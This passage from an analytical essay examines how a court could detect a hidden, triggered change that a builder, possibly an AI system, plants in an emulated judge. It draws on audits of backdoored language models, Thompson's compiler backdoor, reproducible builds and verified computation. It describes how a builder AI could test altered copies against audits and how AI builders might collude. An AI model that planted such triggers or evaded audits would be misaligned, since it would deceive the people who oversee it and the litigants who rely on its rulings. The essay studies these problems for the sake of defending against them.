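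Of the 160 volunteers, 69% accepted at least one reversal as their own view. Three raters, who did not know which statements the researchers had reversed, judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. Volunteers noticed reversals more often when their original rating had been extreme, but they still missed 31.4% of those made to answers at either end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing than the others. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) similarly altered volunteers' answers on political issues during a Swedish election campaign, and the volunteers detected no more than 22% of the changes.

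A volunteer who doesn't mention a change may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* with 64 people, who chose between pictures on a computer that swapped their choice eight times. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, the 41 participants reported 56% of the swaps aloud. When the researchers then told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs again, they identified 84% of the swapped pairs, including most of those they had not reported. Nine of the ten people who had never mentioned a swap said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, widened at both reported and unreported swaps.

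In the second experiment, which used black-and-white faces, people could later identify only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Forgettable pictures may therefore account for some of the earlier results. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks, and that picking out swaps afterwards depends on memory. Other evidence supports their doubts. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), conducted in Argentina, found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they did not notice the alteration, but found no change in how they intended to vote. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people report mismatches more often when the experimenter seems unreliable.

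The judge may notice something strange and keep it to herself, out of politeness or because she assumes that life on a computer is like that. If an auditor tells her that someone may have altered her and asks in private what she has noticed, she should report more, though she may also raise false alarms. The auditor could also look for signs of surprise in her simulated brain activity, which should reveal more than pupil size does.

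But the experimenters changed the record of a volunteer's answer and left her values alone, so she could compare the picture in her hand with her memory of choosing. A hidden change of values alters the judge's values and leaves the record accurate. When she makes a triggered ruling, it is the one she meant to make, and the reasons for it seem to her to be her own. She would have no mismatch to react to, even with an involuntary sign such as widened pupils. Even if Grassi and colleagues are right that most people notice most swaps, it would not follow that she could notice an altered value. She would need something outside the decision to compare it with, such as an old ruling or the opinion of a copy of herself from before the case.

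The experiments apply more directly to a change in the output channel, where software alters a sentence of her ruling after she has written it. If she reads the published version the next day, she is in much the same position as the people in the park. She would probably notice a reversed verdict, but she might miss a softened sentence on page 31, and might well defend it if a journalist asked about it.

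### A better builder than the ones in the experiments

Copying helps the builder as well as the auditor. Before delivering the emulation, the builder can run every published audit on an altered copy, see which ones reveal the change, adjust the copy and try again. It can repeat this many times, and if it doesn't care about the copies, it won't be held back by the ethical concerns that limit the auditor.

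Some of the language models in which research teams planted hidden behaviour were hard to detect, even though the teams had far fewer resources than a builder that can turn a brain scan into a working person. Such a builder may also be much more capable than those teams and than its own auditors. Arbital's *Informed oversight* argues that one agent can have trouble judging another's work well enough to reward it correctly, even when the judge is the smarter of the two. The auditors of an emulation may not be smarter than its builder. Christiano's contest requires a distinguisher as competent as the builder, and people may only be able to get one from another AI system whose work they cannot follow either.

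However, a system can have the capability without a motive to use it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. If Cohen and Hutter are right, we should have little reason to fear a deliberate plot by a builder whose only training target is the judge's behaviour. This conclusion does not cover cases where owners order a change, because the builder then has a second target.

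A capable builder may also have blind spots. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* predicts that practical AI systems will be very powerful in some respects and worse than humans in others. A builder might set trillions of connection strengths correctly and still not know what an experienced court clerk would find odd. The builder can prepare only for audits it knows about or can guess, so auditors gain something by keeping their methods secret and choosing their cases after delivery.

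### Which findings transfer

Auditors of the loyal language models learned almost nothing until they knew whom the loyalty served, because general questions rarely create a situation in which the loyalty shows. This problem comes from how people search, so auditors of an emulated judge would probably also need to suspect the right party.

The success rates should not carry over. A figure such as 35.5% is one auditor's success rate on one collection of altered models, and nobody can convert it into a probability of catching an altered emulation. An emulation might reveal more than those models did because a human mind's values are connected, or less because a more skilled builder prepared it.

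A hidden change may be harder to plant in an emulation, because its connections come from a scan and not from training text that somebody could poison. But without training text, auditors also lose the check that worked best against the secret loyalty, which was reading the training conversations.

The finding that hidden behaviour can survive safety training is mostly irrelevant here. The audit was meant to protect the judge's values from outside alteration, so a court would not want to improve her answers by retraining her.

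Self-report is weak evidence for both language models and emulated people. The judge's sincere assurance that nobody has changed her should count for little. A vague feeling that somebody has changed her should also count for little, unless she can point to a ruling that an auditor can replay.

Leakage into near misses is harder to predict. An altered preference would probably spread further in an emulated person than in a language model, through her memories and her need to be consistent. But a builder could simulate years of her life in advance and correct for the spread. No one has yet measured how far such a change would spread in a mind copied from a brain.

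## How would a hidden change differ from the person's own rare behaviour?

Suppose an auditor tests the emulated judge with a mock banking collapse. In the test, a finance ministry official rings her late at night, says there is no time to hear the other side, and tells her to freeze the accounts of a company that competes with the builder's owners. She signs the order. Her old colleagues insist that she would never have done this. If they are right, the auditor has found a trigger. But she never had to rule on a banking collapse while she was alive, so her colleagues can only guess what she would have done.

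To interpret any test of an emulation, an auditor needs a baseline for what the original person would have done in the same situation. In ordinary cases, the judge's past rulings provide one. Rare situations usually have no such record, which gives a builder good reason to put a hidden change there. An auditor who triggers the change sees a surprising decision and cannot tell whether it came from the builder or from the judge herself.

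### What Milgram's volunteers did

People are bad at predicting what anyone will do under unusual pressure. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, told 40 men that they were helping with research on memory at Yale University. Each man tested a "learner" strapped into a chair in the next room and shocked him for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, and one group was labelled "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner was playing a part and received no shocks. He pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts, then fell silent. If a man wanted to stop, the experimenter had four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session only if the man still refused after the fourth.

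Fourteen psychology students read a full description of Milgram's obedience experiment and predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would go to 450 volts. But 26 of the 40 men in the experiment did (65%), and none stopped before 300. Observers who knew the procedure and watched through one-way mirrors also kept underestimating how far the men would go. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists expected only 4% to reach 300 volts. People misjudged themselves too. In a Milgram survey cited in Doris (1998), *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, people expected to go to about 150 volts on average, and nobody expected to pass 300.

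Small changes to the set-up made a great difference. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 volunteers, of whom 43.6% went to the end. The rates in single versions were far apart:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Somebody else pressed the switch | 37 of 40 |
| The learner cried out from the next room (the usual baseline) | 25 of 40 |
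| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The volunteer held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Two fellow "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| The volunteer chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Researchers still argue about how much the volunteers believed the shocks were real. Milgram's men rated the last shocks as extremely painful, at 13.42 on a 14-point scale. But in 91 conversations recorded right after the sessions, most of the obedient volunteers said they had continued because they thought the learner was not really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019). Haslam and colleagues add that the experimenter often went beyond his four replies. Disbelief is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people also obey when the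 shocks are real. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports 27 refusals among about 800 volunteers in such research.

The colleagues' certainty about the judge is therefore weak evidence. They know her far better than the students knew Milgram's volunteers, but they have never seen her take a call like that one, and people were wrong even when they predicted what shocks they themselves would give.

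An auditor may learn more from how the judge signs the order than from the fact that she signs it. Many of the men who obeyed in Milgram's experiment sweated, trembled and groaned, and he concluded that they were often acting against their own values. A judge whose values the builder had changed would have no such conflict, so an auditor who found no stress in her simulated brain would have a reason for suspicion, though only a modest one, because some of the men who obeyed stayed calm throughout.

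People who obey also differ in how they do it. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of 136 recordings. No fully obedient volunteer followed the whole procedure. They broke its rules in 48.4% of the shock sequences, most often by reading out the next question over the learner's screams. Volunteers who later quit broke the rules in 30.6% of the sequences they completed. An auditor could compare details like these only if someone had recorded the original person under similar pressure.

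### Is there a character to copy?

Some philosophers concluded from such experiments that people have much less character than we suppose. According to *A Response to Harman*, Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that there is no evidence for character traits and that people who explain behaviour by traits are overlooking the situation. *Indispensability of Character* (2001) identifies Milgram's experiments as his main support.

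Doris defends a milder position called situationism. He doubts that people have "robust" traits, such as an honesty that holds across very different situations, but accepts "local" traits, which are stable within one narrow kind of situation. His opening example is a 1972 study in which somebody dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a coin in the return slot helped, compared with one of the 25 who had not. Two attempts to repeat the study in the 1970s found no such effect, so it deserves less weight than Milgram's results.

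If Doris is right, an unaltered person is a loose collection of local traits, some admirable and some not, that need not fit together. A hidden conditional change would add one more narrow disposition that does not fit the rest. The colleagues' complaint that the order was out of character would then be weak evidence of a change, because people often act out of character. A questionnaire about broad traits would also be a poor way to predict behaviour on the night of the banking collapse, even for a perfectly faithful emulation.

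DePaul, defending character, thinks the results are pretty much what Plato would have predicted. Doris considers another defence, that true virtue is so rare that the failures of ordinary volunteers do not count against it. But neither defence helps an auditor, who wants to know what this particular judge would do, virtuous or not.

A steady character can produce surprising behaviour. Milgram explained his results by a conflict between two deeply ingrained dispositions, one against harming people and one towards obeying legitimate authority. The rates in the table fit this well. As the learner moved from the next room to the same room to direct contact with the volunteer, the number who obeyed fell from 25 to 16 to 12 out of 40, as we would expect if people have a lasting concern for others that grows with nearness. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared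 to being solely an examiner*, cite evidence for another steady disposition, a dread of confronting the experimenter. An average of 11.25% of volunteers went to the end when they could stop without a direct clash, compared with 54.61% when they could not. The situation also cannot explain why 26 men went on and 14 refused when all 40 faced the same one. Some of that difference was probably due to chance, but some must have come from differences between the men.

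On this account, the judge had a definite likelihood of signing if an official rang at midnight. It depended on her brain, and neither she nor her colleagues knew it. A faithful emulation might be the first to reveal it, and the auditor would have trouble telling whether the behaviour came from the judge herself or from sabotage.

### Finks and masks

A disposition is a property that something can have without showing it. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and a judge is impartial even when she isn't hearing a case. The obvious way to define a disposition is by what would happen under certain conditions. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a judge is impartial towards a company if she would decide any case involving it on the merits. Doris understands traits and virtues in roughly this way, but requires only that the behaviour be markedly more likely than chance.

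C. B. Martin gave a counterexample to this definition in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994). On the conditional account, a wire is live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes it live at that moment. The wire counts as live on this account, even though it is dead until a conductor touches it. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it. Testing either wire by touching it with a conductor always gives the wrong answer about whether it was live beforehand.

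Alexander Bird, in *Dispositions and Antidotes* (1998), described interference that leaves a disposition in place. If someone swallows a poison and then takes the antidote, the poison keeps its power to kill, but the antidote stops the process that would have caused death. Philosophers also speak of masked dispositions, and their usual example is a fragile glass that survives a fall because it is packed in foam.

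A hidden change can either remove a disposition or mask it. Suppose the simulator leaves the judge's connection strengths as the scan recorded them, but alters how certain cells fire from when the owners' name appears in a brief until she signs her ruling. Her impartiality towards the owners then disappears exactly when a case calls for it and returns afterwards, like the live wire that goes dead when touched. If software in the output channel rewrites her ruling instead, she is impartial throughout, but the software masks her impartiality. A change that stays inactive during tests makes her biased in her working life, and the test removes or masks that bias.

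The auditor therefore has to distinguish whether the judge is impartial from whether she would decide impartially if a case came up, which is what a litigant cares about. A builder could truthfully certify that her values match the original's even though a fink in the simulator guaranteed that the owners would win.

Ordinary people have masked dispositions too. Doris allows that Milgram's obedient volunteers may have been compassionate people whose compassion gave way to the experimenter's insistence. The experimenter worked on dispositions his volunteers already had, whereas the builder added something that was never in the altered judge's brain. Behaviour alone may not reveal this difference, because a decision to obey can look the same either way.

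### Where a baseline could come from

Testing the living original in the same situation would give the best evidence. Even a situationist can accept such evidence, since Doris allows that people behave consistently when much the same situation recurs. But somebody has to think of the situation before the scan and then stage it. Asking the judge what she would do is no substitute, because people asked to predict their own behaviour in Milgram's experiment said they would stop at about 150 volts, and most of the actual participants went further.

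Ethics boards restrict what anyone may stage. Grzyb and Dolinski ended their version of Milgram's experiment at the tenth switch, 150 volts, and told volunteers at least three times that they could leave and keep their payment. Even so, 36 of 40 in the usual set-up pressed all ten switches. Many of Milgram's volunteers apparently suspected that their situation was staged, and the judge might also suspect that the midnight call was an exercise. The baseline would then record how she behaves in exercises, which may differ from how she behaves when she thinks a call is real.

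A staged emergency also yields only one observation of the original person, who can get a first midnight call only once. The auditor can rerun the emulation a thousand times from the same saved state with different random numbers. Suppose the original refused to sign and the emulation signs in 30% of runs. The two results are compatible, because a person with a 30% chance of signing would have a 70% chance of refusing on any given night.

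Population norms are easier to get. Doris suggests that the safest prediction for a particular situation is often that a person will behave as most others would. A court could put the mock emergency to a hundred living judges and count how many sign. The comparison helps more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the builder has made an emulated person obey any order to the end. If the emulation goes to 450 volts in Milgram's usual version, where 62.5% of people did, the auditor should raise that estimate to only about 1.6%. If it goes to 450 volts in the version where volunteers chose the voltage, and where only 1 in 40 went that far, the estimate should rise to about 29%.

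Norms also can't reveal a change that makes the copy more typical, because they leave out how one person differs from the rest. If the original would have been among the 14 men who refused, and the builder turned the copy into one of the 26 who went on, the copy would be doing what most people do. A builder that wanted a compliant judge could make her only as compliant as average. But a faithful copy of an unusually stubborn judge would look suspicious.

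A second emulation, built independently from the same scan, could show how the original person would have behaved in situations that nobody had thought of while she was alive, as long as its builder did not share the first builder's bias.

The personality shift that Linssen and Koene expect after uploading weakens a comparison with the living original more than it weakens the other two baselines. If the emulation signs the order and the original refused, the builder can blame the loss of her body or the strangeness of waking up in a computer, and nobody could disprove it. A second emulation would have gone through the same upheaval, so much of the shift should cancel out when the two emulations are compared.

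Norms from living judges are also poorly suited to an emulated person. Linssen and Koene note that psychological norms are likely to mislead when testers apply them to people from a different culture, and an emulated person's circumstances would be stranger than any foreign culture. Suitable norms would have to come from other emulations. If one builder had made them all, they might all have the same change, and signing the order would then look normal.

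### A change that never takes effect

Suppose an auditor reads the judge's software after ten years and finds code that checks briefs for the owners' hidden signature. The logs show that no signed brief ever arrived, so the judge has decided every case as a faithful emulation would, and it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong.

Harry Frankfurt's paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) suggests that her responsibility, at least, is unaffected. Frankfurt rejected the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will take control of him only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wanted, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as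 responsible as if Black had not existed, because Black played no part in what happened.

Unlike Jones, the judge could have decided any of those cases differently, because nothing would have overridden her decision while no signed brief arrived. A closer parallel to Jones would be a change that takes effect only when she is about to rule against the owners. If the owners appear before her once, with the better case, and she finds for them on the merits, then by Frankfurt's reasoning the ruling is her own and she deserves any credit or blame for it.

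Critics of Frankfurt ask how Black can know in advance what Jones will decide. They argue that if some earlier sign guarantees the decision, Jones was never free in the way responsibility requires, and if nothing guarantees it, Jones could have decided otherwise. The owners of an emulated judge could well have such a sign, because they could give an exact copy of her the same case and the same random numbers and see the copy's decision first. But this doubt about responsibility applies equally to an emulation that nobody has altered, so it gives no special reason to excuse the altered judge.

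By Frankfurt's argument, the judge is responsible for her ruling, which she made honestly. But the company that lost to the owners can still complain that the hearing was unfair, because it could not have won.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom is the absence of domination. On his account, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not they use it. His standard case is a slave whose kindly master never gives an unwelcome order. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, the slave would be free, which Pettit thinks is plainly wrong.

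While the owners hold the signing key, the judge is like the slave. They have let her be impartial for ten years, and they could have ended that with one brief. Many legal systems protect human judges' tenure for a similar reason. A judge whom a minister could dismiss at will lacks independence, even if no minister has ever dismissed one. The owners also have power over everyone who might face them in her court.

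Some philosophers reply that only the probability of interference matters, so if the owners are certain never to use the key, nobody has lost any freedom. The judge also escapes some of the usual effects of domination. A slave learns to flatter his master and watch what he says, but the judge has no reason to do either because she does not know she has a master. These are fair points about how much harm she has suffered, but they do little to reassure a court, because it cannot verify that the owners will never be tempted to use the key, and a large enough lawsuit might change their minds.

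Pettit's account does not cover every hidden change, because domination requires someone who holds the power. If a builder's slight bias has unintentionally made the judge unreliable in cases about her makers, nobody can choose when the bias takes effect. The same is true of a change triggered by a banking collapse, unless somebody can cause one. Such a judge is defective, and people may be hurt when the condition is met, but nobody dominates her. If the owners destroyed the only copy of their key, their domination would end, although the software would still contain the check for it.

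The two philosophers' views support different decisions about the judge's past rulings and her future cases. If the court can trust the logs, it can let her ten years of rulings stand, because she made them without any influence from the change. But it should not let her hear another case until somebody has removed the check or put the key beyond the owners' reach.

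## Can the building be checked instead of the finished mind?

If tests of the finished judge cannot rule out a hidden change, a court could ask for evidence about how the builder made her. Programmers have faced a similar problem for decades, because they rely on tools whose output they seldom read.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into an executable, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Most compilers are themselves programs that an earlier compiler translated. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how he had used this to hide a change that nobody could find by reading source code.

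Thompson first altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result accepted a secret password as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source code. He compiled the altered source once, kept the executable, and restored the original source. From then on, anyone who used that executable to compile the clean source got a compiler with both alterations.

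This is a hidden conditional change triggered by the source code of two particular programs. Something similar could happen with an emulation if the builder also writes the software that people use to repeat or check the builder's work. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", but people cannot follow this advice with an emulation, because building one by hand would take millions of working years.

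### A second compiler

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) sets out a way to expose Thompson's change without reading the executable. The method uses a second compiler unrelated to the suspect one. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998.

Let A be the suspect executable, S its source code and T the second compiler, and write c(S, X) for the executable that compiler X produces from S. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the method has four steps:

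1. Use A to compile S. The result should be A again. If it is not, somebody has failed to record how A was made, and the comparison in step 4 would fail for innocent reasons.
2. Use T to compile S, which gives B = c(S, T). B's bits will differ from A's, because T translates in its own way. But B should do the same job as a faithful A, since both carry out the instructions in S.
3. Use B to compile S, which gives C = c(S, B). B and a faithful A do the same job, so they turn the same source into the same bits.
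4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A contains Thompson's change, C will differ from A. The change is not in S, so nothing would cause T to put it into B, or B to put it into C. If C and A match, A does what S prescribes, so anyone can learn what A does by reading S.

Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated it on several compilers, including the widely used GCC. He assumes that T and all the other equipment contain no triggers that would affect this test, though T may be slow and have other faults. He also assumes that T interprets the programming language as S requires, and that the compiler is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. A match proves only that the executable corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to check that the source is harmless.

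This procedure compares every bit, including any that encode a hidden change, so the auditor doesn't need to look for a trigger. A change that would stay inactive for fifty years is as easy to detect as one that takes effect every day.

### A sealed scan and a public recipe

The scan and a published recipe for building the emulation would take the place of source code. The recipe would cover every step from aligning the images to fitting the parameters, as well as the simulator and the software for the judge's input and output channels.

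When the scan is finished, its custodians publish a fingerprint of it, a short string of characters calculated from the data that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single pixel. The scan stays private because it holds the judge's memories. Several builders then receive copies, check them against the fingerprint, and carry out the recipe separately. Each publishes a fingerprint of its finished emulation. If these match, the emulations are identical to the last bit, so a builder could have departed from the recipe only if all the others did so in the same way.

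Nobody has to understand the emulation to check how it was built. The check also covers all four places where a change could be, as long as the recipe covers them.

The builders should not share tools that nobody has checked. If they all use the same program to align the images, and its executable has a hidden change, their emulations could all inherit the same fault and still match. Wheeler's method can help by checking the compilers that produced such programs.

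Making the steps repeatable would take a lot of work. Computers round off as they add, so the same numbers added in a different order can give slightly different totals, and processors that share a long calculation do not always finish in the same order. Fitting also usually starts from random values. Two honest builders could therefore produce different emulations unless the recipe fixed the order of every sum and supplied every random number. Where people correct a traced axon by hand, their corrections would have to be part of the recorded input, since they would not make all the same judgements twice. Even for ordinary software, Wheeler found that many companies do not keep enough information to regenerate their own executables.

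If two builders disagree, the court can find which one departed from the recipe without repeating the whole build. Each builder keeps a fingerprint of its work after every step. The court compares the fingerprints at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a build of a trillion steps, about 40 comparisons locate the first step where the builders differ, and the court reruns only that step on a machine it trusts. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, notes that replication with refereed disputes needs only one honest provider among several.

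The court also has to make sure that the file it runs is the one it compared. Wheeler describes a computer that presents a clean executable for inspection and runs a different one. He suggests shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from its storage. For the emulated judge, the court could load the agreed file onto its own computers. The files match only at delivery, because her memories start to change as soon as she hears a case.

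### Who guards the scan?

A fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the scan since its publication, but the images may have been wrong already. A builder that also designed the microscope or its software could redraw some synapses before anyone sealed the data. Every builder using the scan would then reproduce the change, so their emulations would match.

The custodians could check for this if they keep the slices of brain. After the scan is sealed, they draw slices at random and photograph them again with a microscope from another manufacturer. If 3,000 slices all match their sealed images, the rule of three puts the share of altered images below one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. One advantage over sampling the judge's behaviour is that the images are sealed before the custodians choose which slices to check, whereas an altered emulation can behave well when it detects a test.

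The sample could still miss a small change. Cutting a 15-centimetre brain into slices 30 nanometres thick gives about five million slices. If the builder altered the images of only 50, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 3% chance of including one. But the custodians can make such a precise change difficult by sealing the images of each slice as soon as the microscope takes them. The builder would then have to choose which synapses to redraw before it had seen the rest of the brain, without knowing what most of them connect to.

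Some microscopes photograph the face of a block of tissue and then shave that face away, so it can't be photographed again. Even when a slice survives, two photographs of it are never identical, so the custodians would have to decide how much difference to tolerate. Wheeler describes the same difficulty with computer chips, whose small defects would cause false alarms in a strict comparison. He thinks a machine tool is much less likely to be able to secretly corrupt the hardware it makes than a compiler is to corrupt software, because the tool usually works at too low a level to recognise a worthwhile target. A microscope that images one slice at a time has a similar limitation, but a computer that stores every image before releasing any does not.

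### Proving that a procedure was followed

A court may not want to give a judge's memories to several companies, or may find only one builder with enough computing power. Verified computation could help in both cases. The builder carries out the recipe and produces a mathematical proof that it did so, which the court can check with far less work than rerunning the recipe. The proof can be zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about the private data except that the claim is true.

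A method called the sumcheck protocol, which many of these proofs use, shows how checking can be so much cheaper than computing. Suppose the builder claims that about a billion numbers (2^30) add up to v. It treats them as the values of a polynomial g with thirty variables, each set to 0 or 1. It then sends the auditor a polynomial g₁ in the first variable alone, which is supposed to be the result of adding up g over all settings of the other 29. The auditor checks that

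g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v

and then picks a random number r and asks the builder to justify the value g₁(r) in the same way, using the next variable. After thirty rounds, the auditor needs only one value of g, at a point the builder could not predict, and can check it against data that the builder sealed beforehand.

A builder that lies about v has to send a false g₁. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the auditor picks r at random from p possible numbers, the lie escapes detection in any one round with probability at most d/p. With d = 2 and p around 2^61, the chance that it escapes detection through all thirty rounds is less than 1 in 10^16. The method is well suited to simulating and training networks, because both consist largely of long sums of products.

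Random choices need separate protection. In one of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, the cheating trainer runs the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that merely covered the procedure and the data would accept this. They give three ways to close the gap:

- The auditor supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it drew them properly.
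- Several servers, not all of them dishonest, generate them together.

In a simple version of the joint method, each server seals a number, they all open them at once, and the last digits of the total become the random choice. One honest server is enough to make the result unpredictable, though the rules must cover the case where a server does not open its number.

Most such proofs also work in exact whole-number arithmetic, while brain simulators work with rounded decimals. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed what they believe are the first efficient proofs of this kind in which both sides compute approximately. An honest result within a small distance of the exact answer always passes, and a result beyond some larger distance almost always fails. This is a theoretical advance, but a court may not need it, because the court wants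 to know whether the builder followed the recipe, and the recipe can specify how to round. An approximate proof would also let a dishonest builder choose among all the results within the tolerance.

### The price of a proof

A proof takes little computation to check but a great deal to produce. Xia and colleagues report that for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of further training takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for an emulation whose parameters took a month to fit, producing the proof would occupy the same machines for more than 80 years. The ratio could easily be higher, because this form of training adjusts only a small add-on to the model, while the builder of an emulation has to set every connection in a brain.

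Proving a full training run is harder still. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is long, often involves randomness, and has steps that each depend on the ones before. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say it takes too much computation to be practical for the kind of models behind chatbots. They cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an old and fairly small image classifier.

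The computing time required may fall. A system called VFT reportedly takes 17 to 31 seconds per step and can combine the proofs of many steps into one certificate, though Xia and colleagues warn that results from different hardware and settings are not directly comparable.

Liang and colleagues prove a finished model's test score instead of its training, which takes less computation. The trainer seals the model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the trainer proves what score the sealed model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the calculations they measured took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. Because the model is sealed first, the trainer cannot adapt it to the questions, which would also be useful for testing an emulation. But like any other test, this one can miss a hidden change that the questions don't trigger.

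| Method | Approximate cost | What the court must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Three builders run the recipe | 3 times the build | At least one builder is honest |
| One builder proves each step | 1,000 times the build or more | The mathematics and the proof software |
| The build runs inside protected hardware | Little extra | The chip maker and its design |

At these prices, a court that can find several builders would do better to repeat the build. All three methods show only that someone followed the recipe.

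### Two builders that both cheat

Suppose each of two builders has a 1% chance of cheating. If the chances are independent, both will cheat in

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

cases. In general, the probability is 0.01 × q, where q is the chance that the second builder cheats if the first one does. If q is 50%, both cheat in 1 case in 200. More builders may not help much. If there is a 0.5% chance that a common cause corrupts every builder at once, then even a hundred builders leave a risk of 1 in 200.

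When builders follow the same recipe, they can hide cheating only if they all produce the same altered bits. Two builders that each favoured their own owners would produce different bits and reveal the cheating. Builders could still produce matching alterations if they colluded or had a common origin. Two copies of one AI system might depart from the recipe in exactly the same way without communicating, so a court should not count them as two builders.

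The safest second builder might be ordinary software rather than an AI system. Running a complete recipe takes a lot of computing power but little judgement, so a public computing centre could do it. Wheeler also points out that the defender has an unusual advantage, because an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might use, while the defender has to protect only the one chosen and can choose it late or keep it secret.

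Independence is harder when builders design their own recipes. Two emulations of the judge made by different methods would differ in almost every number, even if both were faithful. The court could then compare only their rulings, so it would again find a hidden change only if the comparison happened to include the trigger. It would also be relying on the designers not to make the same mistakes.

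Knight and Leveson tested that hope in a 1984 experiment, published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

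Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The programs with common faults came from both universities, so shared teachers cannot be the whole explanation. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students largely agreed about which ones. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is not true once a computer has rounded the numbers.

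Supporters of the multi-version approach criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covers one small problem and concludes only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that they are useless. Later work gives little reason to assume independence. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would not do much to reduce shared failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

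AI programmers make shared mistakes too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, when about 115 such failures were expected. Among pairs of faulty versions from different coding systems, 87 out of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

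Several versions were still better than one. When Ron and colleagues took every possible group of three versions and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 per million tests to 131. The experiment used a single programming task, and the systems had probably learned from much of the same text.

The students made honest mistakes on a problem with known answers. Designers of emulation recipes would probably share mistakes where the images give the least information, such as when they have to guess a synapse's strength from its size. AI designers with similar training might also share a bias, perhaps a slight preference for AI companies in general. Unlike the students, they might have reasons to cooperate. Nobody can measure q for systems like these, so a court that relied on 1 in 10,000 would have no evidence for it.

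### When nobody can follow the recipe

All of these checks assume that the recipe is sound. If the recipe itself contains the change, honest builders will reproduce it, their fingerprints will match, and a proof will confirm that they followed the recipe exactly.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that verified computation suits a customer who knows what procedure to run and rents only the machines to run it. They leave to future work the much harder problem of protecting a customer who also rents the expertise. The court is in the second customer's position if the builder designed the recipe and no person can follow it.

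Publishing the recipe would still help a little. Outsiders could study it for years, and if the same recipe were used for everybody, a fault found in another person's emulation would count against the judge's too. But readable steps can mislead. Wheeler mentions programming contests in which people write malicious source code that looks correct. A recipe might also include a neural network trained to trace axons, for example, and readers could not tell from its millions of published weights what it does in rare cases. The builders could retrain the network from public data as part of the recipe, but then someone would have to check the data.

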